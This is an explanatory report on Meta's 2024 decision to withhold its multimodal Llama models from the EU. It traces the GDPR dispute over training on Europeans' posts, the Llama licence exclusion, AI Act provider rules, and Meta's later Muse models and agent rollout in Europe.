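# Meta's July 2024 decision to withhold multimodal Llama models from the EU

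## The July 2024 announcement and the privacy dispute behind it

In July 2024 Meta, the American company that owns Facebook and Instagram, said it would not release its upcoming multimodal AI models in the European Union. The models belong to Llama, Meta's family of large language models (the kind of system behind chatbots). The newest version at the time, Llama 3, had come out in April and powered the company's assistant, Meta AI. Llama models are open-weight, which means Meta publishes the trained parameters and anyone who accepts the licence can download and build on them. Where Meta releases Llama therefore affects outside developers as well as users of Meta's apps.

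The American news site Axios broke the news on 17 July in *Scoop*. Meta told the site that it would release a multimodal Llama model "over the coming months, but not in the EU", and blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". A Meta spokesperson confirmed the statement to Euronews the next day (Kroet, 2024, *Meta stops EU roll-out of AI model due to regulatory concerns*).

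A multimodal model handles more than one kind of input, in this case text, images, audio and video. Meta's statement mentions only one such model and gives no end date for withholding it, but Axios reported that Meta would withhold future multimodal models too. Meta still planned to release a larger, text-only version of Llama 3 to customers and companies in the EU, and The Decoder gave late July as its release date.

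Meta planned to build the multimodal models into many products, including software for smartphones and its Ray-Ban smart glasses. The glasses would suffer most in Europe, Meta told the news agency AFP, in *Meta will delay latest AI in EU over 'unpredictable' regulation* (2024), because the coming updates were to let wearers translate signs and get help with foreign languages. European companies would not be able to use the models either, despite the open licence, and Axios added that firms outside the EU might be unable to offer Europeans products built on them. (Meta put the bar into the licence terms that autumn.)

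### From the March notice to the June pause

The announcement arose from a dispute over Meta's plan to train its models on what Europeans had posted on Facebook and Instagram. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, governs whether Meta may do this. It has applied since 2018 and also covers Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which together with the EU make up the European Economic Area (EEA).

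Under the GDPR, a company may use personal data only if it has one of six legal bases. One is consent, where people agree beforehand (opt-in). Another is legitimate interests, which allows a company to use the data without asking, provided that people's rights do not outweigh its interest; people can then object (opt-out). The choice matters a great deal because many people never respond to privacy notices, and a company can use their data under legitimate interests but not under consent.

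Meta runs its European business from Dublin, so its lead privacy regulator in the EU is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). According to the DPC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), Meta informed the regulator in March 2024 that it would rely on legitimate interests to train AI models on user data. The DPC raised several concerns, and Meta changed its plan so that it would notify users directly, publish more explanation, offer a practical way to object, and wait at least four weeks after the notice before training. Meta told Axios that it had briefed regulators months ahead and had received only minimal feedback, which it had addressed.

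The public learned of the plan in May, when Meta announced in *Bringing Generative AI Experiences to People in Europe* that it would begin notifying people in Europe and the United Kingdom. Meta said it would rely on legitimate interests under both the GDPR and the UK's Data Protection Act. The new privacy policy would take effect on 26 June. At this stage the DPC seemed satisfied. It told the Irish news site The Journal (2024) that Meta had dealt with its enquiries and would use only public posts by adults, "posts not comments". However, Meta's own description in June included public comments.

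Users had problems with the objection form almost immediately. According to the DPC's annual report, users in some countries could not open it, nobody could object from within the mobile app, and some who got through saw an error message or never learned whether their objection had counted.

On 4 June the Norwegian regulator wrote that the legality of Meta's approach was doubtful. Two days later noyb (2024), a privacy organisation based in Vienna, filed complaints with the authorities of 11 countries: Austria, Belgium, France, Germany, Greece, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland and Spain. noyb ("none of your business") is chaired by the lawyer Max Schrems and had brought many earlier cases against Meta. It asked for an urgency procedure, which under the GDPR lets a national authority impose a temporary halt without waiting for the lead regulator. The Hamburg Commissioner for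 Data Protection's *AI training with personal data on Instagram and Facebook* (2024) advised users worried about the plan to object before 26 June, and noted that European regulators were still working out whether Meta could rely on legitimate interests or needed consent.

Meta met the DPC on 13 June, and its pause in training on Europeans' posts became public on the 14th. A couple of weeks later, according to Axios, the company received dozens of questions from privacy regulators across the region. Training was still on hold when Meta made its statement about Llama in mid-July.

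### noyb's objections and Meta's defence

noyb's *Complaint* (2024) to the DPC runs to 36 pages and alleges breaches of at least ten articles of the GDPR. Most of its weight falls on legitimate interests. A company relying on that basis has to pass a test with three steps: it must have a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary to achieve it, and people's rights must not override it. noyb argued that Meta failed all three.

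On the first step, noyb argued that Meta had never named an interest. The privacy policy gave the aim as developing and improving "artificial intelligence technology", which noyb called a means. noyb compared this to giving "airplane", rather than going to Paris, as the aim of a trip. A purpose that broad would cover a chatbot, a credit-scoring system or a military drone. noyb also cited the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Bundeskartellamt* (case C-252/21). On noyb's reading, the court had denied Meta a legitimate interest in using people's data for advertising, so an undefined use of even more data could hardly qualify. This is an argument by analogy, since the court had not considered the training of AI models.

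On necessity, noyb pointed to existing AI systems trained on far smaller datasets, according to *Meta Under Fire*, a summary of the complaint on AI-Regulation.com. On the balancing test, noyb cited the number of people affected (about 400 million in the EEA) and the age of the data, which went back to 2007 and included long-dormant accounts. It also argued that nobody posting holiday pictures in 2010 could have expected this use of them.

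Two further criticisms would apply even if Meta had a legitimate interest. The first was that the GDPR gives extra protection to sensitive data, such as ethnicity, religion or political opinions, and legitimate interests cannot justify its use. noyb said Meta had admitted in earlier cases that it could not separate such data from the rest. Simon McGarr, an Irish solicitor, made a similar point to The Journal about posts that mention someone's sexual orientation or medical condition. The second criticism was that training cannot be undone. Meta's form promised only that an accepted objection would apply "going forward", so anyone who objected after training had begun could not get their data out of the model. The Hamburg regulator also warned users of this.

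noyb also went through the objection process click by click. Meta's email led to a login page, and the login led to the user's news feed instead of the form, so that people had to return to the email and click again. The form then asked for a country and an email address, both of which Meta already had, and for reasons. When noyb entered "no reasons given" as its reason, Meta approved the objection within 50 seconds. noyb took this as evidence that the field was there only to put people off, and it is hard to see what else the field was for if nobody was weighing the answers.

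Meta published its fullest defence on 10 June, in *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* by Fratta (2024), its global engagement director for privacy policy. Fratta called legitimate interests the most appropriate balance between people's rights and the need to process public data at the scale that AI training requires. She said the models learn patterns, such as colloquial phrases and local references, and were not designed to identify individuals. Meta would exclude private messages between friends and family and anything from the accounts of under-18s. It had sent more than two billion notifications and emails since 22 May, the objection form was three clicks away, and Meta would honour every objection from Europe. Fratta added that Google and OpenAI had already trained on Europeans' data. This has no bearing on whether the practice is lawful, though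 it may be a fair complaint about unequal treatment.

The two sides were partly arguing about different things. noyb read the privacy policy literally, as allowing Meta to use almost everything it held, public or not, except chats between individuals. Fratta described what Meta intended to use for the time being, which was public posts, comments, photos and captions. Fratta also wrote that Meta expected to use other material later, such as people's conversations with its AI features. A regulator could have accepted the intended use and still found the policy's wording much too broad.

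### Who stopped the training

Axios wrote that Meta "was ordered to pause", and Kroet wrote that the Data Protection Commission (DPC) had "told Meta to postpone" its plan. The regulators described the pause more gently. *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (2024), a three-sentence statement dated 14 June, welcomed "the decision by Meta to pause its plans" and said that the decision followed intensive engagement. The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had also received complaints from users. Its *Statement in response to Meta's plans to train generative AI* (2024) thanked Meta for having "responded to our request to pause and review" its plans.

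Meta also called it a request. In an update to Fratta's post on the same day, the company said it was "disappointed by the request" from the DPC, which it said the Irish regulator had made on behalf of its European counterparts. The DPC later wrote in its annual report that it had requested a pause so that it and the other authorities could evaluate the legal basis, and that Meta had agreed voluntarily. Axios's verb is therefore too strong, because the DPC made a request and issued no formal order.

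It is less clear how free Meta was to refuse. That summer the DPC learned that X, formerly Twitter, had begun training its Grok model on users' posts before putting promised safeguards in place. The DPC asked X to stop, X declined, and on 8 August the DPC applied to the Irish High Court for an order, the first time it had used that power. X gave way during the proceedings. Meta could not have known in June that this would happen, but the regulator already had the legal means to stop the company.

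noyb told the story differently again. In its notice on the pause, noyb (2024) said that the DPC had first approved the plan and had then made a "U-turn" once other regulators pushed back. This fits the DPC's relaxed tone in May and its wish in June to consult its peers, though noyb was inferring the pressure and conceded that nobody had explained the change. The pause also weakened noyb's own request for urgent action. In August the Austrian regulator refused to open an urgency procedure, partly because Meta had already stopped, as noyb recorded in its case log *C081-06 Meta Platforms Ireland Limited*.

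### From training data to a withheld model

The dispute was about training on Europeans' posts, so it is not obvious why it should prevent Europeans from using a model. Meta stated only one of the two plausible reasons.

The unstated one is legal. If a developer trains a model on personal data unlawfully, the unlawfulness might carry over to the finished model, so that offering it in the EU would be a further breach. Fines under the GDPR can reach 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, and a breach involving an open-weight model is especially hard to remedy because the developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. In mid-2024 it was unclear whether the law worked this way. According to the DPC's annual report, regulators had no consensus early that year even on whether personal data used in training remains personal data inside the model. The Hamburg regulator argued in July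 that merely storing a language model does not count as processing personal data, as TechGDPR's *Data protection digest 5-19 Jul 2024* (2024) reported. In September the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, for its view. The Law Society of Ireland's *EDPB aims to give clarity on personal data and AI* (2024) lists the DPC's questions, including what follows if a developer builds a model with unlawfully processed data. The board answered in December, months after Meta's decision.

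This risk would have been smaller for a model trained without the disputed posts. The DPC says that because of the pause, Meta used no EU or EEA user data for AI training. Some risk could remain, since Europeans appear in photos that other people upload, and noyb argued that Meta could not cleanly separate European data from the rest.

Meta did link local data to the quality of its assistant, Meta AI. In the June update, it wrote that without the data "we'd only be able to offer people a second-rate experience", so it could not launch Meta AI in Europe for the time being. In July a Meta representative gave Axios a similar reason, saying that training on the data was key to making products reflect the region's terminology and culture. noyb replied to the June statement that Meta could easily solve this by asking users for consent and training on the posts of those who agreed. Schrems compared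 Meta's stance to "collective punishment".

ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* noted that Meta had not said exactly what concerns led to its July decision. The representative who spoke to Axios complained mainly that European regulators were taking much longer to interpret existing law than their counterparts elsewhere. The complaint had some basis. According to William Fry's *European Regulators Chime in on the Interplay between Data Protection and AI*, the DPC published its first official guidance on AI and data protection on 18 July, one day after the Axios report and four months after Meta had first brought its plan to the regulator.

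The law in question was the GDPR. Axios reported that Meta's problem was not the AI Act, the EU's new law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Meta still planned to release the multimodal model in the United Kingdom, which had kept a nearly identical data-protection law after leaving the EU. The company told Axios that it did not see the same level of regulatory uncertainty there, although the British regulator had also asked for a pause in June and Meta had put its training on British users' posts on hold.

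## How the Llama licences shut out EU developers

Meta put its decision into effect through the licence for Llama 3.2, the first Llama generation with multimodal models, which it released on 25 September 2024. The licence comes in two documents. Section 1(a) of the main agreement, Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), grants a worldwide, royalty-free right to use, copy, modify and distribute the models. Section 1(b) makes an acceptable use policy part of the agreement. The policy mostly lists prohibited uses of Llama, such as creating malware or operating critical infrastructure, but two sentences near the end concern the EU. They also appear in full on Meta's *Llama 3.2 11B Vision*, a download page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

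The EU exclusion consists of two sentences. Under the first, the Section 1(a) rights to any multimodal model in Llama 3.2 "are not being granted to you" if you are an individual domiciled in the EU or a company with its principal place of business there. The second exempts "end users" of products and services that have such a model built in. Someone in Italy may use an app that contains the model, but may not build such an app. Because Meta withholds the licence, an Italian developer who gets the files from a third party still has no permission to run them.

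Llama 3.2 came in four sizes, named for their billions of parameters. The 11B and 90B models accept images and text and reply in text, so the exclusion covers them. The 1B and 3B models handle only text, and EU developers could use them like anyone else. None of the four handled audio or video, although Meta had talked in July about models that would.

EU developers lost less than the sizes of the two vision models suggest. Meta built these models by attaching a separately trained image component to Llama 3.1, a text-only model with no EU exclusion. According to Oracle's *Announcing Meta's Llama 3.2*, the 90B model has the same text abilities as the earlier Llama 3.1 70B. EU developers lost only the image abilities, such as captioning photos or answering questions about a scanned contract. Meta officially supported image tasks only in English, even for developers with a licence.

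Meta also blocked downloads from the EU. Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* quotes the notice on the vision models' Hugging Face pages: "Meta-llama has disallowed access to this model in the EU." The notice concerned downloads from the EU, whereas the licence depends on where a person or company is based, so a Spanish developer visiting New York could presumably have downloaded the model without any right to use it. The block also applied to an American visiting Madrid, who did have that right.

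### Who counts as an EU developer

The policy's wording is enough to decide the first two cases in the table. Meta gives answers for the other four in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*.

| Case | May they build with the multimodal models? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A hobbyist who lives in France | No | The hobbyist is domiciled in the EU and may only use finished products |
| A company with its headquarters in Germany | No | Its principal place of business is in the EU |
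| A US company with developers in its Berlin office | Yes | The company holds the licence and may have its EU staff do the work |
| An EU resident whom a US company employs directly | At work only | The employer's licence covers the job but not private projects |
| A non-EU subsidiary of an EU company | Yes, on its own | EU affiliates may not take part in development or distribution |
| A US company that sells a product to EU customers | Yes | The customers are end users |

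As a result, an engineer in Berlin who works for an American company may build a product with the vision model, and the company may sell it to Germans, but an engineer on the same street who works for a German start-up may not build it at all. Whatever Meta intended, the exclusion gives foreign companies an advantage over local ones in the EU market.

American companies often employ their German staff through a German subsidiary, and Meta's answers don't make clear whether those staff may work on development. Meta allows a US company to use developers "in its EU office", but it bars EU-based affiliates from taking part in development when the licensee is a non-EU company. A German subsidiary could count as either an office or an affiliate. Anyone who is unsure can email Meta, which decides such requests case by case.

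Meta's FAQ permits companies outside the EU to offer Europeans products that contain the new models, as the last row of the table shows. Axios had warned in July that they might be unable to. The warning was more accurate for cloud companies that rent out the models themselves, because their customers are usually developers. Oracle offered the two vision models from data centres in Chicago, London and São Paulo and told customers that use was restricted in the EU. Neither the licence nor the policy defines "end user", so it is unclear whether a European company counts as one if it only sends requests to a model on someone else's servers.

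The exclusion covers only the EU. A company in Oslo gets the full licence, even though the GDPR also binds Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. This does not look like careless drafting, because Meta's lawyers were evidently aware of the wider area when they wrote "European Union" in the policy. Under the main agreement, licensees in "the EEA or Switzerland" contract with Meta's Irish company and everyone else contracts with its American parent. The *Llama 3.3 Community License Agreement* (2024) keeps that wording.

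### From Llama 3.3 to Llama 4

Meta released Llama 3.3 on 6 December 2024 with the same exclusion in its policy, but this time it had no practical effect because the 70B model was text-only. A Hugging Face user, ptrdvn, asked in *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?* whether the exclusion applied, and a member of Meta's Llama team replied that it covered only multimodal models.

The exclusion covered both Llama 4 models that Meta released in April 2025, Scout and Maverick. Oracle's *Use Meta Llama 4 in OCI Generative AI* describes both as natively multimodal, meaning that a single model processes text and images. Meta kept the two sentences about the EU in its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), changing only the version number. A third, much larger model, Behemoth, was still in training and remained unreleased in March 2026, according to *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for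 Global AI Technical Governance* (2026).

EU developers therefore could not license any version of Llama 4. The exclusion covers multimodal models however they are used, so even a Dutch company that wanted Maverick only for writing text was shut out. The newest Llama model it could license was Llama 3.3. Llama 4 officially supported 12 languages, including French, German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, but developers based in France, Germany, Italy, Portugal and Spain could not build with it.

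The restriction was easy to miss because the main agreement still grants "worldwide" rights. Durner (2025) first wrote in *Llama 4 released* that there were apparently no limits on use in the EU, then found the restriction in the policy and corrected the post. A few days after the release, the Dutch news site ioplus reported in *European Union excluded from Llama 4 multimodal models* (2025) that European companies could neither install nor adapt the models. ioplus guessed that the AI Act was the cause, but Meta had said in 2024 that its problem was with data-protection law.

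Meta has not lifted the exclusion from these models. On 25 August 2026, its FAQ still listed the exclusion for Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4. By then, however, the same website also offered Muse Glimmer, a newer model that Meta released under the Apache 2.0 open-source licence.

### Effects on developers and the open-source objection

The evidence of harm to European developers consists mostly of individual complaints and questions. In *Request for Compliance with EU Regulations*, a public post on Hugging Face, the solutions architect Molnar-Kalo asked Meta to open the Llama 3.2 vision models to EU residents and to work out any legal obstacles with regulators. Molnar-Kalo argued that vision models as such do not conflict with EU rules. Posts like this one are evidence that people wanted the models and could not get them, but not of how many projects European companies dropped or switched to a competitor's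 model.

The policy contains no exemption for research, a use raised in a Hugging Face thread titled "Usage for *research* purposes in EU". It mentions only individuals and companies, and a public university is arguably neither. In its FAQ, Meta tells academic institutions to apply for permission if their use is prohibited or unclear.

The exclusion also added to an older dispute over whether Meta may call Llama open source. In *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, the Open Source Initiative accused the company of falsely promoting the models as open source. The organisation maintains the Open Source Definition, which bars software licences from discriminating against people or groups and from restricting fields of use. It considers Llama 3 in breach of both conditions. It described the EU exclusion as a new restriction, added to those in Llama 2 "without explanation".

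The organisation overstated the exclusion somewhat when it wrote that Meta barred anyone in the EU from using "the model", since text-only models and finished products remained available. This does not affect its main point. Llama would fail the definition even without the sentences about the EU, because Meta forbids a long list of uses and requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission. Meta comes close to conceding the point in its FAQ, where it answers the question of whether Llama models are open source by saying that they have "a bespoke commercial license".

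### Who is responsible for an excluded model

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of free and open-source models are exempt from some duties, including preparing technical documentation for regulators, unless a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, explain which licences qualify. A licence does not qualify if it requires extra permission above a certain number of monthly users. Under the guidelines, anyone interested must also be able to obtain the model, and safety checks on users must not discriminate unfairly by country of origin. The guidelines do not mention Llama, but Meta's 700-million-user threshold alone seems to rule out the exemption.

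The guidelines also deal with developers who keep a model out of the EU. The AI Act puts the main duties for a general-purpose model on its "provider", normally the company that develops it and first makes it available on the EU market. These duties, which have applied since 2 August 2025, include a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. A difficulty arises when a developer supplies a model only outside the EU and a second company builds it into a product and sells that product in the EU.

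In that case, the Commission still treats the original developer as the provider, unless the developer has excluded the model's distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including its use in products meant for the EU. The company selling the product then becomes the provider and would be responsible for a model it did not train. It might struggle to summarise training data it has never seen.

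Meta's exclusion probably does not meet this test. It bars EU-based developers from using the models, but expressly allows companies elsewhere to sell products containing them to EU customers. On a plain reading of the guidelines, Meta would remain the provider of Llama 4 once such a product reached the EU. This is uncertain because the Commission did not explain how a developer must word an exclusion, and *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* (2025), by the law firm Paul, Weiss, describes the guidelines as non-binding. Meta first used the exclusion ten months before the guidelines appeared, so it could not have drafted the wording with this test in mind.

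The Chinese company Tencent has written a broader exclusion for several of its Hunyuan models, which generate images, video and 3D objects. At the top of the licence for Hunyuan 3D 2.0, Tencent (2025) states in capital letters that the agreement does not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Tencent opened the licence for its December 2024 video model with the same sentence, and used it again in September 2025 for HunyuanImage 3.0. Unlike Meta's exclusion, which depends on where the developer is based, Tencent's depends on where the licence applies, so moving the work to an American company would not help with a product meant for Europe.

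This left at least one European user unsure about the model's output as well as the model itself. Arunderan asked in *Hunyuan License?*, a post on a forum for image- and video-generation software, whether someone living in the EU could put videos made with the model on YouTube or use them commercially. Tencent's wording comes closer than Meta's to the clear exclusion the Commission describes. If it qualifies as one, a company that built a Hunyuan model into a product for the EU would become the model's provider under the AI Act and also be using the model without a licence.

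## What Meta released in Europe from 2025 to 2026

In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) issued Opinion 28/2024 in answer to questions the DPC had sent it in September. The opinion gives national regulators general criteria for judging AI models and does not rule on any company's plans. Three parts of it are relevant to Meta's dispute.

The board first considered when a model counts as anonymous, which matters because the GDPR does not apply to a model that contains no personal data. It rejected the idea that every model qualifies. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely both that someone could extract data about a person in the training set and that the model would reveal such data in reply to a prompt. Regulators have to consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. They may also expect more resistance to attack from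 a model that is open to the public than from one that only a company's employees can reach. Open-weight models therefore face a hard test, since anyone can download the parameters and probe them for as long as they like. The Hamburg regulator's more permissive view from that summer did not become the common European position.

The board accepted that a developer can in principle train a model on the basis of legitimate interests, without asking for consent. It kept the three-step test that noyb had accused Meta of failing. First, the interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative; the board gave a chatbot that assists users as an example. Second, training must be necessary, with no less intrusive way to reach the same aim. Third, in the balancing test, regulators should ask what people could reasonably have expected, which depends partly on whether their posts were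 public and whether they knew it. Safeguards such as a waiting period between notice and training, or an unconditional right to object beforehand, can tip the balance in the developer's favour.

The board's position favored Meta more than noyb, because it meant that training without consent could be lawful. But the board also required a clearly stated interest, so noyb could still make its earlier argument that Meta's stated purpose was too vague.

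The board's third answer covered unlawfully trained models. If the model is anonymous, the earlier breach does not affect its use. If it still contains personal data and the developer uses it itself, regulators must judge case by case whether the breach makes that use unlawful too. A different company that deploys such a model should first check whether the developer trained it lawfully. Regulators can impose fines or, in serious cases, order a developer to delete the model. Releasing a multimodal Llama model in 2024 therefore carried legal risk but would not automatically have been unlawful, and some of the risk would have fallen on European companies that built on the model.

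### Training on Europeans' posts begins

Meta revised its plan after the opinion and told the DPC that it would begin training on 27 May 2025. The DPC consulted the other European authorities and made recommendations. In its *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), published on 21 May, it listed the changes that Meta had made:

- Meta notified all users again and gave them longer to respond.
- The objection form was easier to use, worked inside the apps and worked in every European country.
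- Users could switch all their published posts from public to private, which kept the posts out of the training data.
- Meta added measures to remove identifying details, filter the training data and filter what the model produces.
- Meta updated its risk assessments and its written case for relying on legitimate interests.

Several of these changes fixed the faults of the 2024 objection form, and the data measures went further. But Meta still relied on legitimate interests and left it to users to object, which had been noyb's main complaint.

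The DPC did not declare the training lawful. It said it would keep monitoring the objection forms, and it required Meta to report on how well the safeguards were working. The DPC expected the report in October 2025 but did not promise to publish it, and its contents do not appear to have become public.

The Verbraucherzentrale of North Rhine-Westphalia, a German consumer organisation, applied for an injunction to stop the training. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused it on 23 May, four days before the training was due to start. The court made only a summary examination, as urgent cases allow, and found no breach of the GDPR. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in training AI and that, given how much data training requires, no less intrusive method would be as effective. In balancing that interest against users' rights, the court counted in Meta's favour that it would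 use only public posts, which search engines could find anyway, and that users could object or make their posts private.

Sensitive data was the harder issue. The court recognised that the training set would include such data, some of it about people who appear in other users' posts. But it read the GDPR's ban on using sensitive data narrowly, and held that for these third parties the ban applied only once they asked Meta to remove their data. This follows the EU Court of Justice's approach to search engines, which also handle sensitive data without looking for it. The comparison is open to challenge because a search engine can remove a link, while Meta cannot easily remove a post from a trained model.

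The consumer organisation had also invoked the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms, which restricts companies from combining personal data across their services. The court saw no such combination, because Meta was not linking a person's Facebook data to their Instagram data. After the ruling, the Hamburg regulator dropped the urgent ban it had been preparing, and Meta began training on 27 May. In August 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein rejected another injunction application, filed by the Dutch foundation SOMI, for lack of urgency. Neither court gave a final judgment on whether the training was lawful.

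### The assistant and the glasses

By then Meta had launched its assistant, Meta AI, in the EU. In *Europe, Meet Your Newest Assistant*, published in March 2025, Meta announced that the assistant would come to 41 European countries, including those in the EU, through Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It had been available in the United States since September 2023. Meta wrote that the European launch had "taken longer than we would have liked" and blamed Europe's "complex regulatory system".

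Europeans got a reduced version of Meta's assistant. Meta described the launch as a first step. The assistant could chat in six European languages, search the web, and find posts and short videos on a given subject. American users also had personalisation and memory, so the assistant could use what they had told it before. Meta said it aimed to reach parity with the United States over time.

Meta launched the assistant in Europe two months before it began training on Europeans' posts. This weakens its June 2024 argument that it could not launch there without those posts, though the lack of local data may well have made the European version worse.

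Soon afterwards, in April 2025, Meta announced that people wearing its Ray-Ban glasses would be able to ask the assistant about what they were looking at, in the EU countries where it offered the assistant on the glasses. Less than a year earlier, Meta had warned that the glasses would suffer most from its decision. Europeans could now use a multimodal assistant that Meta ran itself, but the Llama licence still barred European developers from building one with Meta's models.

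### From Llama to Muse

In April 2026 Meta introduced Muse Spark, its first new model in a year and the first from its new research division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. People could use the multimodal model through Meta's products, but developers could not download it anywhere, including in the United States. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described this closed release as a turn away from Meta's open-weight strategy for Llama.

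Meta placed Muse Spark on the EU market on 8 April 2026, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the model, which the AI Act requires. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Image, another model in the family, gives the date as 7 July.

The summary for Muse Spark lists "publicly shared posts from Instagram and Facebook" among its training data, and Meta answered yes when asked whether it had trained the model on what users type into it. Meta did not say how many of the posts came from Europeans, but it had been free to use Europeans' posts for almost a year when Muse Spark came out. Two years after withholding its multimodal models during a dispute over such posts, Meta was offering Europeans a multimodal model.

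The rest of the summary gives little detail. Where the official form calls for the most relevant websites the developer collected data from, Meta instead referred readers to a page about its web crawlers. Meta also stated that it had not signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary set of commitments that companies can use to show compliance with the AI Act.

In July 2026 Meta began selling developers access to Muse Spark 1.1, an updated version of the model, through the Meta Model API. This online service lets outside companies send requests to a model on Meta's servers. According to *Meta Sparks A Price War*, also from DeepLearning.AI, it opened as a preview with a waiting list, for the United States only. European companies could not yet buy access, although Meta had placed the model on the European market three months earlier.

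### The return of open weights

On 10 August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a multimodal model available to European developers. It has 30 billion parameters, takes text and images as input, and replies in text. Meta made it by distillation, training it to imitate a larger model, Muse Spark. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) emphasised that people can run it on their own hardware, which is useful for work with private documents. Its compressed version fits on a single high-end graphics card.

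Meta's model card, *Muse-Glimmer-30B-GGUF*, lists the licence as Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that grants worldwide rights regardless of where a user lives or a company has its headquarters. NVIDIA's listing for the model, *Muse Glimmer*, gives the deployment geography as "Global". A start-up in Berlin that could not license any version of Llama 4 could therefore download Muse Glimmer, adapt it and sell the result.

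Muse Glimmer is a small model that Meta describes as generally less capable than Muse Spark. On MMMU Pro, a test of reasoning about images, Meta reported a score of 74, against 73 for a similar-sized model from Google and 75 for one from Alibaba. Meta says the training data includes information from its own products and services, which matters more for the European dispute. By August 2026 Meta had evidently accepted the legal risk of releasing such a model in Europe, even though it could not recall released copies.

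On the same occasion, Meta promised to publish the weights of a much larger model, Muse Spark 1.2, as Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* reported. It did so on 15 October under the name Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies as the same model. Muse Spark Open is multimodal and has 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time.

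Muse Spark Open's terms are less generous than Muse Glimmer's. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta said it was using its own Muse Model License, with "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free. The announcement mentions no EU restriction, but that does not rule one out, because Meta had put the Llama exclusion near the end of a separate policy rather than in its main licence.

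There is some indirect evidence that no such exclusion applies. Meta named Nebius, a Dutch company, as one of the companies offering the model. Under the Llama 4 terms, a company with its principal place of business in the Netherlands would have needed special permission to do this. Nebius may have such permission, however, since Meta is one of its largest customers and has committed up to $27 billion to it, according to *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026).

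Meta kept its strongest model, Muse Wonder, closed. It launched Muse Wonder three days before releasing Muse Spark Open and described it as the more capable of the two. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said that "we will generally not open-source our most powerful models", and gave safety and capabilities as reasons. Constantin linked this policy to the AI Act's exemption for open-source models. That link holds for Muse Glimmer, whose licence has no commercial limits. It is doubtful for Muse Spark Open, because Meta's phrase "many developers" implies that some need extra permission, which may rule out the exemption, as it seems to for Llama.

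### The Muse agent

Meta's next large consumer product was Muse, an AI agent that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. It runs on Muse Spark and can browse the web, handle email, manage a calendar and make bookings. It keeps working after the user closes the app. Meta launched it in the United States on 8 September 2026, then in Canada, the United Kingdom and finally the EU, according to iTouch.hu's *Meta Muse AI ügynök elérhető az EU-ban* (2026).

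Meta launched Muse in Britain on 24 November, after dealing with two regulators. The ICO, the UK's privacy regulator, said in its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) that it had set out Meta's duties under data-protection law before the launch, in particular the duty to let people understand and control how Muse uses their data. Meta committed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme that lets the ICO examine the technology and users' feedback as the product develops. The ICO did not say that it had approved the product.

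Meta also revised the agent's terms of use in talks with the Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law in the UK. Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026) reported that the authority had not said which clauses changed. But *Meta's UK rollout for its Muse AI agent* (Bambridge, Politico, 2026) compared the published British and American terms and found that Meta is liable for more of the agent's mistakes in the UK. Liability matters more for an agent than for a chatbot, because an agent can send an email to the wrong person or book the wrong flight.

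Meta announced the EU launch of its Muse agent on 7 December in *Meet Muse* (2026). Adults could use it on iPhones, Android phones and the web, and Meta planned to add it to its glasses in the following months, according to GeekRadar's *Meta's Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls* (2026). Users choose which accounts Muse may read, and it asks before important actions such as sending an email or paying for something. On the first day, Meta had not confirmed which European countries it fully supported or what subscriptions would cost there, according to iTouch.hu.

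GeekRadar found that the setting that lets Meta train its models on people's conversations with the Muse agent is on by default. Users can turn it off, which also excludes their earlier conversations from future training. Meta says it excludes interactions containing private messages, such as emails. Meta is again relying on the opt-out approach to consent that noyb attacked in 2024, this time for a product that may give it access to far more of a person's life than their public posts do.

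Europeans waited much less time for the agent than for the assistant. The agent reached the UK 77 days and the EU 90 days after its American launch, whereas the assistant had taken about 18 months to reach the EU. This comparison probably understates the change, because the assistant arrived in the EU without several of its American features. Meta does not seem to have explained publicly why it launched the agent in this order.

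## Did EU regulation keep the models out?

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Daniel Ek, then head of the Swedish streaming company Spotify, argued in August 2024 that EU regulation had kept the models out. Their Economist article, *Mark Zuckerberg and Daniel Ek on Why Europe Should Embrace Open-Source AI* (2024), mixed two complaints that need separate answers. The first was that European rules are too strict, because "pre-emptive regulation of theoretical harms" stifles new technology. The second was that regulators apply the rules slowly and disagree about what they mean. Only the second concerned Llama. Zuckerberg and Ek wrote that Meta had to delay its training "not because any law has been violated" but because regulators had not settled how to proceed, and that this uncertainty kept the multimodal models out of Europe. Meta had said much the same in July. The technology commentator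 Siegler (2024), in *Spotify & Meta Love Open Source AI and the DMA, Wait*, called the article "rather muddled".

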